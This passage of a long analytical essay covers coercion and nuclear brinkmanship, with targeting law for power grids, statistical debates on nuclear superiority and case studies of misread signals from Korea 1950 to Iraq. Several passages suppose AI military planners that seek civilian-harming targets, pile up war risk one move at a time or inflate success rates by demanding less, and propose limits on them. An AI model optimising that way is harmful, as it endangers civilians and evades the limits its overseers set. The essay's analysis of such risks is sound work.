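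Even with a reliable check, a planner that is still rewarded for pressure will search the lawful targets for those whose destruction hurts civilians most. The designers therefore also have to remove the reward, by estimating the chance of success without counting any effect that comes from civilian suffering.

### Power grids

Electricity is the hardest case, because the same cables may supply an air-defence radar, an arms factory and a hospital. Pape noted that a planner might choose power stations either to make civilians miserable or to slow war production, so the strategy can't be identified from a target list alone. Purposes can also be mixed. Venable and Lukasik write that American planners in 1991 attacked Iraq's electricity mainly to disrupt air defences and communications, but were not deterred by the effects on civilians.

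Article 52(2) should be applied to individual parts of a power grid rather than to the grid as a whole. A substation that powers a radar may be a military objective on the night of an air raid but not a week later, if the radar has moved or has its own generator. Lower civilian morale does not count as a military advantage, including under the Pentagon's manual. The civilian harm weighed against the military advantage should include the effects of losing power, such as water pumps stopping or homes going without heat in January.

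In 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court applied these rules when they issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed at civilian objects. For any installation that might have been a military objective, they thought the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive.

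A planner could exclude power infrastructure from its target list by default. To add an installation, an officer would have to name its military user, state the expected military effect and how long it would last, and estimate the harm to everyone else on the same power line. If the only benefit the officer can name is more pressure on the enemy government, the installation would stay off the list.

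## Brinkmanship and nuclear superiority

All four nuclear threats in Pape's count succeeded, and a planner looking for the greatest harm to threaten would soon settle on nuclear weapons. But when the adversary can retaliate with its own, carrying out the threat would also destroy the country that made it. The coercer therefore has strong reason not to carry it out, even if the adversary refuses the demand. The adversary knows this, so *p*, the threat's credibility, stays close to zero.

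### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would fire missiles at Russia to save France. In *The Art of Commitment* he considered several ways to make such a threat believable, including seeming slightly out of control. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling granted that such displays can impress people, but he thought a government that has to look responsible in the rest of its foreign policy could hardly look reckless about nuclear war.

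Schelling's own answer, from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was "the threat that leaves something to chance". The coercer starts something that could end in disaster without anyone choosing it, and keeps going until the other side gives way. Schelling thought this technique best deserved the name "brinkmanship", and compared it to rocking a boat. If one of two people in a boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. The threat is more impressive if the first person starts rocking the boat, because they don't fully control whether it tips over.

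A small risk can be enough to make the target give way when the disaster is large. Suppose the target would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war and 50 by giving way. If *q*, the risk of war after it gives way, is zero, the target should give way once *p*, the risk of war if it holds out, passes 0.5 per cent. The coercer only has to convince the target that there is a one in a hundred chance of events getting out of control, not that it would deliberately start a suicidal war. It must also be able to stop creating the risk when the target starts to comply, or *q* will rise along with *p*.

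Time matters more in brinkmanship than with other kinds of pressure. Schelling's example was a fighter that buzzes an airliner in the air corridor to Berlin. The fighter does no damage unless the two collide, but a collision would be sudden and irreversible. A daily risk of one in a thousand seems tolerable, but it adds up to nearly 6 per cent over two months. Brinkmanship therefore suits demands that the target can meet quickly.

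Some of the risk exists whether or not anyone wants it, because governments can't guarantee their own moderation. When Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962, he said the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from the island with a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. Schelling observed that even if Kennedy had promised a measured response instead, one warhead exploding in North America might have set off all-out war.

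### 27 October 1962

On the Saturday before the Cuban missile crisis ended, several things happened that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft without Moscow's approval. Another U-2, on a flight to the Arctic, got lost and flew over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. Kennedy commented that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word". *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (Blanton, 2022) describes how a cascade of human errors that day nearly started a world war.

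American ships were also hunting a Soviet submarine, B-59, near the quarantine line. They dropped small depth charges to signal that it should surface. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the submarines in its brigade suffered from extreme heat and failing equipment, and they carried nuclear torpedoes, which the Americans didn't know about. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, record that the navy forced another submarine to the surface four days later, still unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

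American tactics blinded and disoriented B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, who panicked and came close to firing his nuclear torpedo, according to History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* (2022). The brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and helped dissuade him. Arkhipov described the incident in public only once, at a conference in Moscow in 1997, and the National Security Archive (2022) published the first English translation of his talk.

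A false alarm had occurred on land earlier in the week. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a collection of essays on new weapons, retells the story from Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*. A bear climbing into a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off intruder alerts at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm announcing the start of war sounded instead, and an officer stopped nuclear-armed interceptors from taking off.

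These incidents fit Schelling's claim that a crisis between nuclear powers carries a real risk of a war nobody has chosen. But they also reveal a gap in his theory. Brinkmanship puts pressure on an adversary through the risk the adversary perceives, which can differ from the actual risk of disaster. The loss of the U-2 over Cuba alarmed both leaders and probably hurried them towards a settlement. The torpedo on B-59 could not have hurried Kennedy, who did not know about it. It made the crisis more dangerous without giving either side more leverage.

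### How much risk a side will run

Let *V* be what a side would gain by winning the dispute and *C* what it would lose in a disaster, both compared with giving way. Let *r* be the chance that standing firm ends in disaster, and assume for now that the rival gives way if it doesn't. Standing firm then yields *V* with probability 1 − *r* and costs *C* with probability *r*, so it beats yielding when

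(1 − *r*)*V* − *rC* > 0

Moving the terms in *r* to one side gives *V* > *r*(*V* + *C*), so the most risk the side will accept is

*r* = *V*/(*V* + *C*)

If *V* is 10 and *C* is 990, the limit is 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent. If the side builds a larger arsenal that could destroy many of the rival's missiles before launch, and this cuts *C*, its own loss in a war, to 490, the limit rises to 10 in 500, or 2 per cent. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argues that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent is more likely to win because it expects to lose less in a nuclear war and can therefore accept a greater risk of one.

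Suppose the rival cares more about the dispute, with a *V* of 50 and a *C* of 950. It will accept a risk of war of up to 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. Superiority doubled the first side's limit, but that limit is still well below the rival's. To match the rival, the first side would have to cut its loss in a war from 990 to 190 by preventing about four-fifths of the damage.

There is much dispute about whether any arsenal could do that. In opening an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser objected to the book's treatment of superiority between states that can each devastate the other even after being attacked first. Kroenig compares how many cities and people each side could destroy. The formula has no term for that comparison, because a side's limit depends only on its own losses. If superiority lowers *C* from 990 to 980, the limit rises from 1 to 1.01 per cent. Superiority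 can also raise the rival's losses, which lowers the rival's limit, but a country that already expects to lose all its large cities doesn't have much more to lose.

### When nobody knows the other side's limit

If both sides know that one will accept a 2 per cent risk of disaster and the other 5 per cent, there should be no crisis, because the first knows it will eventually have to back down and does better to do so before running any risk. The political scientist Robert Powell worked this out in a series of mathematical models from 1987 onwards. In the basic version, two states take turns, and each can give way, attack, or stay in the dispute by raising the risk of disaster another step. Neither needs to raise the risk when each knows how much the other will bear, so brinkmanship happens because governments are unsure of each other's limits.

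That uncertainty changes what a side should do. Suppose the side with a limit of 1 per cent is considering a move that carries a 0.6 per cent risk. If it knew the rival would then give way, the move would be worth 9.94 − 5.94, a gain of 4. If there is only an even chance that the rival gives way, and the side must back down if the rival does not, the expected benefit falls to 4.97 while the expected cost is still 5.94. The move now has an expected loss of 0.97, although its risk is well below the limit.

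A rival that stays in a crisis as the risk rises is probably not timid, so each side's estimate of the other's resolve goes up the longer the crisis lasts. Powell found that the more resolute side does not always win. A state that would accept a 5 per cent risk may quit early if it mistakes a rival that would accept only 2 per cent for one that would accept 10. His 2015 model adds conventional forces. A state that commits more of its army is more likely to win the fighting but also raises the risk of nuclear war, so a strong state may do better to hold some of its forces back.

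A planner that evaluates one move at a time can take on much more risk than it would have accepted at the start. Suppose each move carries a 0.6 per cent risk, and before each one the planner estimates a 90 per cent chance that the rival will back down after it. Each move looks worthwhile because the planner doesn't count the risk it has already survived. After five such moves, the total risk is about 3 per cent, three times the planner's limit.

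### Do superior states win?

Kroenig tested his theory on past crises. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who doubt that nuclear weapons are very useful for coercion, tested the opposite view in *Standoffs*, using Sechser's dataset of compellent threats. Both sides used statistical models to study what sounds like the same question.

| | Kroenig | *Standoffs* |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One nuclear-armed state facing another in an international crisis | One state making an explicit compellent threat against another |
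| Number of cases | 52, from 20 crises | 242, of which 49 have a nuclear-armed challenger |
| What counts as success | The state achieved its basic goals in the crisis | The target met every demand and the challenger used no force |
| Success rates | About 54% for the superior side, 15% for the inferior | 20% for nuclear-armed challengers, 32% for others |
| Main controls | Conventional forces, ability to retaliate after a first strike, stakes, selection into crises | Conventional forces, past conflict, stakes, shows of force, selection into threats |

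With the controls in place, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimate that a threat has a 41 per cent chance of success if the challenger has no nuclear weapons and 29 per cent if it has them. The difference could be due to chance, so they conclude that nuclear weapons don't help, rather than that they hurt. When they looked at superiority itself, challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 16 per cent of the time against targets without them, compared with 33 per cent for everyone else.

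Both results can be true because the studies compare different things. Kroenig compares nuclear states with each other and counts the outcome of a whole crisis, whether or not anyone made a demand. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states with and without nuclear weapons and count only what a threat achieved.

Kroenig's cases come from the International Crisis Behavior project, a long-established database in which about 85 per cent of the crises contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew into the Congo in American aircraft to rescue hostages from rebels, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, although the United States had made no threat and the Soviet Union had conceded nothing. Each pair of states also appears twice, once from each side, so the 52 cases provide less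 information than 52 independent cases would.

*Standoffs* counts a joint threat by the United States, Britain and France once for each country, so twelve of its failures by nuclear-armed challengers come from only five confrontations. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that counting only the main challenger barely changes their findings. Another six failures are South African threats in the 1980s against neighbours that sheltered opponents of apartheid. South Africa didn't admit to having nuclear weapons until 1993, so it is hard to see how its arsenal could have influenced those neighbours.

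In a debate on the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig pointed out that almost nothing predicts success in Sechser's data except a show of force. In 10 of 29 supplementary models, having nuclear weapons made a challenger significantly less likely to succeed, which he took as a sign that something was wrong with the data. Another possible explanation is that states with an advantage use it to demand more. If a strong state demands eight villages, a weak state demands two, and each demand succeeds half the time, the strong state gains four times as much with the same success rate. Success rates don't measure that difference, so a planner scored on its success rate could improve its score by demanding less.

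Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs that nuclear states make demands that are harder to concede. Territory or leadership was at issue in 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands and 72 per cent of other states' demands, so on that measure the nuclear states' demands were easier to concede. Their failed demands include American ones for the release of the crews of two captured ships, the *Pueblo* and the *Mayaguez*. North Korea and Cambodia could have met these demands without harming their own security. This is good evidence against the idea that higher stakes explain nuclear states' low success rate. Nuclear states could still be making larger demands within the same category, since a demand for one island and a demand for a whole province both count as territory.

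They also tested whether nuclear states take more risks, and found that 78 per cent of nuclear challengers and 74 per cent of non-nuclear ones made a show of force. This small difference is weaker evidence against Schelling than it seems, because most of these displays were not brinkmanship in his sense. A warship sent to frighten a country without nuclear weapons creates little shared nuclear risk.

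Kroenig's finding has held up less well under statistical reanalysis. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that it did not hold under other reasonable choices about coding and modelling. Crisis outcomes seemed to depend on whether a state could be sure of retaliating after an attack, not on whether it had more warheads.

### Counting only nuclear threats

Neither dataset was built to isolate threats to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal plays no part in most disputes. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* on Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, compared this to a traffic officer whose holstered gun probably doesn't affect where drivers go. He put the number of overt nuclear threats at 19.

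Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, applied a stricter test, which required a demand to change the status quo and an explicit or tacit threat to use a nuclear weapon if the target refused. Only ten threats since 1945 qualified, in nine cases. They judged three of these threats plausible successes: the United States against Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats against China during their border conflict in 1969.

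Like an earlier version of the study, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) explains the mixed record by how each threat arose. In most crises, the target knows that its opponent has nuclear weapons and can back out early. Targets that stay in have already allowed for the opponent's arsenal. Because of this selection, the arsenal's size no longer predicts who will win, and the outcome depends on what the two sides reveal about their resolve during the crisis. Japan, by contrast, did not know that the atomic bomb existed when it chose to fight, so the surprise forced its leaders to add the weapon to their calculations.

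We can learn little about brinkmanship from Japan. It couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the United States had already used one, so the two sides did not share a risk of disaster. The remaining cases are Cuba and the Sino-Soviet conflict. The Cuban case is hard to interpret because the United States had far more nuclear weapons and also dominated the Caribbean with conventional forces. Schelling thought it was equally important that both sides treated the crisis as a Caribbean dispute and did not spread it to places where Moscow had the advantage.

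Detailed histories don't support either camp very well. In *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987), Richard Betts studied Cold War crises from Berlin to the Middle East and concluded that American presidents who hinted at using nuclear weapons were not consciously bluffing, but were also not prepared to face the consequences if the threat failed. He also disputed the idea of a golden age in the 1950s when the United States could make such threats safely. The presidents in his account had not worked out how much risk they would accept, so the formula for *r* is better as advice than as a description of their behavior.

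Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), argue that researchers get different answers partly because they mix different kinds of crisis. They sort crises by how much a side would gain from using nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. Brinkmanship fits crises where there is little to gain from going first but leaders have limited control. Where leaders keep firm control, a coercer has less risk of uncontrolled escalation to exploit. Superiority should matter more where a first strike could destroy much of the other side's arsenal. Averaging over all crises could hide an effect in one type, but dividing twenty crises among four types leaves about five per type.

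In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) accuse supporters of nuclear superiority of turning weapons built to prevent a catastrophe into tools for extracting concessions. For ordinary demands, where having nuclear weapons has produced no visible benefit, the evidence fits their view better than Kroenig's. Crises in which both sides fear nuclear war are too rare to show whether superiority helps.

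### Risk as something a planner sets

Suppose a government asks an AI planner to get a rival's missiles removed from an island, and lets it propose alerts, patrols and interceptions at sea. In most forms of coercion, the planner chooses a harm and then tries to make its threat believable. In brinkmanship, it chooses *r*, the risk of a war that nobody has decided to start. It can increase *r* by moving the patrols closer, keeping them out longer or raising the alert level.

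The government has to supply *V* and *C*, and the planner's recommendations will depend heavily on them. Halving *C* roughly doubles the risk the planner will accept, as in the example above. An analyst who enters an optimistic figure for missile defences therefore raises that risk, probably without realising it. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that leaders usually avoid nuclear brinkmanship because they want to stay in control. A planner will not avoid it for that reason unless its objective includes staying in control.

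The planner also has to predict how much risk each move adds, with almost no experience to learn from. None of Kroenig's 20 crises ended in nuclear war. If the crises were independent and equally dangerous, that record would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a risk of almost 14 per cent per crisis. Showing that the risk was below 1 per cent would take about 300 crises without a nuclear war. A planner with a risk limit of 1 or 2 per cent could therefore not check whether it had stayed within that limit.

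The benefit is nearly as uncertain. Three of ten nuclear threats succeeded, but with so few cases the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

Engineers estimate the chance of rare accidents in aircraft and power stations by combining the failure rates of the parts. That method would help with some dangers, such as radar faults, but it works only for failures that someone has thought of. Probably no one at Volk Field had planned for a false alarm caused by a bear in Duluth. The danger on B-59 depended partly on which officer happened to be aboard, and the main witness described it 35 years later.

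Designers can simulate as many crises as they want, but *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that systems trained on such synthetic data may make wrong predictions in a real crisis. Leo Keay, who runs nuclear crisis simulations with language models, writes in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that the simulations are meant to explore possible paths, not to predict outcomes. They may well show a staff a route to war that it had overlooked. But the chance of an accident in a simulation is set by its designers or by the model playing it. A planner that learns *r* from simulated crises therefore learns their assumption about that chance, however many crises it trains on.

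Learning from real crises would be worse in one respect. A planner that wins concessions by running a 2 per cent risk of disaster will avoid disaster 98 times in 100, and each time the result will seem to confirm its method. Over 35 such crises, the chance of at least one disaster is more than half.

It is safer for the government to restrict which actions the planner can propose than to set a ceiling on *r*, because nobody can measure *r* and the ceiling would only limit the planner's own estimate. The government can forbid the planner from proposing to apply pressure by forcing submarines to the surface, flying near nuclear bases or handing launch authority to local commanders. The planner should also count any risk of accidental war only against a plan, with no credit for the fear that the risk creates.

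These restrictions would give up some leverage, since fear of losing control probably helped settle the Cuban missile crisis. But much of that fear came from the crisis itself, and even a planner that minimizes *r* will not reduce it to zero.

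## How signals were misread in four crises

Kennedy never heard of the torpedo on B-59, so it put no pressure on him. More often, a government notices what its adversary says or does but misinterprets it.

*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) offers 14 hypotheses about how governments misjudge each other's intentions. The most important is that people fit new information into what they already believe. In 1795, for example, the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had apparently moved, crossed out his first observation, and so missed the chance to discover Neptune. Jervis did not think this tendency was necessarily irrational. An astronomer who gave up a good theory at every odd reading would make no progress, and governments also have to allow for deception.

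Governments also tend to see the other side as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Officials see the muddle behind their own policies, but usually see only the results of anyone else's. In the late 1880s, German and American agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle the dispute. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy.

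Finally, people who aren't hiding their intentions assume others can see them. That assumption can be wrong even within one army. In November 1941 Washington told the American commander in Hawaii to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but the commander thought it meant sabotage.

### Two models with opposite advice

Suppose a rival moves missiles closer to the border. In what Jervis later called the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is testing how much resistance it will meet. A concession would encourage it to go further, so the right response is to stand firm. In the spiral model, the rival is afraid of being attacked. A firm response confirms that fear, so the rival arms further, and each side takes the other's precautions as proof of hostility. The right response in this case is to reassure the rival.

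Under the deterrence model, the missiles result from a low *p* in the inequality (*p* − *q*)*H* > *D*, because the rival doubts that aggression will bring punishment. Under the spiral model, they result from a high *q*, because the rival expects to be attacked even if it behaves well. Sending more bombers might fix the first problem but would probably worsen the second.

The government can't tell from the missiles alone which model applies. While Hitler demanded only areas where ethnic Germans lived, his demands fitted both unlimited ambition and a wish to unite all Germans. His takeover of the rest of Czechoslovakia fitted only unlimited ambition. Jervis thought Cold War scholars who recommended firmness and those who recommended reassurance differed mainly in their view of Soviet intentions. He complained that the spiral theorists, who recommended reassurance, gave little evidence for their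 view. A rival can also be both ambitious and frightened, and then a government has to make its threat and its assurance believable at the same time.

### Korea, 1950

By the end of September 1950, American-led United Nations forces had routed the North Korean army and were about to follow it across the 38th parallel. China had no embassy in Washington, so on the night of 2–3 October Zhou Enlai summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. Zhou told him that if American troops crossed, China "yao guan", which can mean to take care of something or to take charge of it. According to the columnist Wang Xiangwei, Zhou had discussed the English translation with his interpreter beforehand. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950) records Panikkar's worry that his government would need 18 hours to act on his telegram, while the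 Americans might cross within 12. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

Zhou's warning reached Washington largely intact. On 5 October the State Department told its embassies that Zhou had said China would send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did (Webb, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, 1950). Most senior officials in Washington did not believe the warning.

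The CIA distrusted India as a messenger because it thought India was biased against American policy. Others thought China had missed its chance to intervene. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (1950), a telegram sent four days before Zhou's warning, Alan Kirk reasoned that the logical time for China to intervene was when UN forces held only a small area around Pusan. Since it had not, he thought its threats were probably a bluff. His reasoning made sense if China wanted to help North Korea conquer the South, but if China wanted to keep American troops away from its border, it had no reason to act until North Korea started losing.

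On 12 October the CIA told Truman that full-scale Chinese intervention was "not probable in 1950". The CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950) listed good reasons for and against intervention. Intervening would keep China from sharing a border with a Western-style democracy and protect its electricity supply from the Yalu River. But it would also risk a ruinous war with the United States, reduce China's chance of a UN seat and make it more dependent on Moscow. Covert aid would bring most of the benefits at less risk.

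The estimate made an exception for a Soviet decision to wage global war. American officials generally regarded China as a Soviet instrument and saw no sign that Moscow wanted such a war. An internal history, CIA (1955), concluded that the estimators had discounted Chinese troop movements and Zhou's threats mainly because of this assumption about Soviet intentions. They had also grown more confident each time China failed to react, first to the American landing at Inchon and then to the crossing of the parallel.

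Washington was also signaling that it had no designs on China. Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed that he and Truman had made this clear, and that a Chinese attack would therefore be "sheer madness". He wrongly assumed that China could see his intentions. Panikkar had reported that Chinese leaders thought the Americans meant to carry the war into Manchuria and restore Chiang Kai-shek.

*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko 2007) shows that American officials read Zhou's warnings differently. Edmund Clubb, who ran the State Department's China office, thought Zhou might mean it. His colleague U. Alexis Johnson suspected a partial bluff but proposed sending only South Korean troops north to avoid the risk. Even the doubters became more worried as warnings accumulated, though not enough to change the policy. On 15 October General Douglas MacArthur assured Truman that any Chinese force would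 be "slaughtered". Within four days Chinese divisions were crossing the Yalu, and in late November they launched an offensive that drove the UN forces back below the parallel.

The Chinese government was less united than Zhou's warning suggested. When its leaders met on 4 October, most thought it too risky to send troops, according to a record of the meeting on commonprogram.science, a website of early Communist Chinese documents. Mao Zedong favoured going in. He first reported unanimous agreement on 13 October, in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (1950). The leaders had agreed to send troops even without Soviet air support. An American analyst could have correctly judged on 4 October that Beijing was hesitant and still been disastrously wrong about what it would do within two weeks.

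China also concealed its best evidence, as Japan had in 1904. Sending troops openly into North Korea before the Americans crossed the 38th parallel might have deterred the Americans, but sending them secretly gave China a great tactical advantage. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) models this dilemma and finds that a strong state may even pretend to be weak, so an observer can't safely treat the lack of an impressive signal as proof of weakness.

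### The same troops, two conclusions

In September 1950 many officials worried about Chinese troops gathering in Manchuria. James Wilkinson, the American consul general in Hong Kong, doubted the reports and suggested that any troops there had been "planted for U.S. consumption". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how reasonable people can disagree in this way.

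Suppose two observers both think there is a 20 per cent chance that a neighbour will attack, and both then see its troops move openly towards the border. Let *A* be the neighbour's intention to attack, *B* its intention to bluff, and *M* the visible movement. Then

P(*A* given *M*) = P(*A*) × P(*M* given *A*) ÷ [P(*A*) × P(*M* given *A*) + P(*B*) × P(*M* given *B*)]

The first observer thinks a real attacker would almost have to move troops this way (probability 0.9), while a bluffer would seldom go to that expense (0.3). That observer's estimate that an attack is coming rises from 20 per cent to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or 43 per cent. The second observer thinks an attacker would hide its troops for surprise and a bluffer would parade them. This reverses the two probabilities, so the estimate falls from 20 per cent to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.72), or 8 per cent.

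The two estimates can move in opposite directions only if the observers disagree about what an attacker would do differently from a bluffer. Different prior beliefs about how aggressive the neighbour is are not enough. If one observer had started at 50 per cent and the other at 5, and both had held the first observer's view of how attackers and bluffers behave, both estimates would have risen, to 75 and 14 per cent.

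That makes it hard to persuade the second observer by adding force. If the neighbour sends another visible column and both observers treat it as independent evidence, the first observer's estimate of the chance of an attack rises to 69 per cent, while the second's falls below 3 per cent. A planner that modelled only the first observer would record a strong signal and might recommend a third column.

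Some evidence fits two explanations equally well and should not change anyone's mind about which is right. In April 1940 British and Norwegian officials detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic, and took the course as confirmation. But ships on their way to invade Norway would have started on the same course. Jervis thought the sighting should not have made the officials more confident in their guess, though he did not think the guess was foolish.

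### Nixon's secret alert, 1969

In October 1969 Richard Nixon raised the readiness of American nuclear forces around the world without telling the public. Burr and Kimball (2002) report in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* that nuclear bombers stood at higher alert for nearly three weeks, and that air defence forces, tactical aircraft and missile submarines in the Pacific also prepared for action. They connect the alert with Vietnam. Nixon was determined to settle the war and resented Soviet aid to Hanoi, so he apparently wanted Moscow to fear what he might do next and press Hanoi for concessions.

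This was part of what Nixon called his madman theory. A 1972 memorandum published by the National Security Archive records Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explaining to a defence official that adversaries were supposed to fear that the Americans were "crazy" and would escalate much further. The administration had tried other signals in 1969. A plan from Kissinger's assistant, Alexander Haig, included bombing Communist bases in Cambodia, which began secretly that March (Los Angeles Times, *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*).

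Nixon relied on Soviet intelligence to detect the 1969 nuclear alert and pass its message to Moscow. Bombers and submarines had to behave unusually enough for Soviet analysts to notice, but not so unusually that journalists would. No public demand accompanied the alert, and the commanders who carried it out did not know its purpose. *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2011) reports that even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff received no explanation, and that State Department historians with full access to the classified American record could not definitively explain why Nixon ordered the alert. One rival explanation is that he wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China, since the two countries had fought on their border that year. If those historians can't tell which message Nixon meant to send, a Soviet analyst with only radar tracks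 and intercepted radio traffic had little hope of working it out.

Jervis suggested that people who spend a long time on a plan tend to think its message will be obvious to everyone. Nixon and Kissinger had spent months considering how to frighten Hanoi and Moscow, so they knew what the alert was supposed to mean. Soviet leaders were thinking about China and the coming arms control talks, among other things. There is little sign that they connected the alert with Vietnam, and no concession followed. Nixon dropped his plans for a major escalation that autumn, and American troops kept fighting until 1973.

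It is also possible that Soviet leaders understood the message and decided that Nixon was bluffing, or that they could not make Hanoi give in. A clearer message would have helped if they had misunderstood, but otherwise it would only have made the bluff easier to identify. A planner that observed only Moscow's silence could not tell whether to make its next signal clearer.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, some Soviet officials apparently mistook a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, for a threat. It was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons without moving the forces that would fire them. It used new communication formats and simulated a move to the highest level of alert. NATO officers assumed that Soviet observers, who watched such exercises every year, would recognise it as training.

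NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983 came at a bad time. Soviet air defences had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets within minutes. Soviet leaders remembered Germany's surprise attack of 1941, and their own planners had considered using an exercise to conceal preparations for war. Since 1981 the KGB had also been instructing its officers abroad, under Operation RYaN, to look for signs of a coming nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government ministries.

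Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that he and his colleagues did not believe in such an attack. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow could then treat reports made out of obedience as evidence. Gordievsky also said that during the exercise, KGB headquarters sent its stations a message wrongly reporting an alert at American bases.

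The Soviet military responded by raising the readiness of some air units in East Germany and Poland, including aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising American readiness. If he had interpreted it using the deterrence model and recommended a show of strength, Soviet officers would have had one more reason to think the exercise was preparation for a real attack. The exercise ended on 11 November as planned.

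Historians and intelligence officials still disagree about how close this came to war. In a May 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not believe an attack was imminent, and attributed much of their alarming talk to politics, including their campaign against the Pershing missiles. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, reviewed the evidence. It criticised the confidence of the earlier assessment and thought that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles disputed that in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing from archives in the former Soviet bloc that the bloc's intelligence services knew they were watching an exercise and that its leaders did not panic.

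The air alert is good evidence that some officers took precautions, but they could have done so without believing war was likely. Officers might prepare for an attack they think has a 1 per cent chance of happening. Miles's view of the top leaders seems better supported, since nobody has produced a record of them preparing to strike first because of Able Archer. Describing "the Soviets" as terrified or calm repeats the mistake of treating a large government as one person.

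The scare had a useful effect in Washington, however serious it really was. Ronald Reagan had found it hard to believe that anyone could fear an American attack. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them the United States had no such intention. His public language towards Moscow became more conciliatory in January 1984.

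### Saddam Hussein and Washington

American troops captured thousands of hours of recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, along with millions of pages of documents, so historians can compare what Washington meant with what Saddam told his advisers.

In July 1990, with Iraqi troops massing near Kuwait, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam that the United States wanted better relations and took no position on his border dispute, but wanted him to settle it peacefully. Critics later called this a green light to invade. The historians Hal Brands and David Palkki found in the captured records that Saddam already regarded the United States as an enemy. He had never forgotten its secret arms sales to Iran during his war with that country, and he suspected it of conspiring with Kuwait to ruin Iraq's economy. A leader with those beliefs was unlikely to trust friendly words. Nobody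 tried a sterner warning, but in the terms used here his *q* was high, so one might not have stopped him either.

Many US officials misread Iraq's troop buildup on the Kuwaiti border. Encouraged by Arab leaders who had spoken to Saddam, they thought he was bullying Kuwait for money and perhaps a strip of land. He invaded on 2 August 1990 and took the whole country.

Over the next five months the coalition made its threat clear by assembling more than half a million troops and giving Saddam a deadline. But Saddam had told Glaspie that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle, and he still expected heavy casualties to make Washington settle. The coalition drove his army out of Kuwait in February 1991 with few losses. George H. W. Bush then stopped the fighting because he had achieved his stated aim. Saddam thought the Americans had stopped because they were afraid to go on,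 much as Hanoi had seen weakness in American bombing pauses. He counted his own survival as a victory and, despite the defeat, still largely believed that Americans lacked the nerve for a costly war.

By 2002 Iraq had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but it had destroyed much of its arsenal secretly in 1991 and had obstructed inspectors for years. American analysts were convinced it was still hiding weapons. That winter, facing invasion, Iraqi officials ordered units to make sure no traces of old programmes remained. American intelligence intercepted an order to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, played it to the UN Security Council in February 2003 as evidence of concealment. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied the captured records for the US military, concluded in *Saddam's Delusions*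 (2006) that such orders were part of an attempt to comply.

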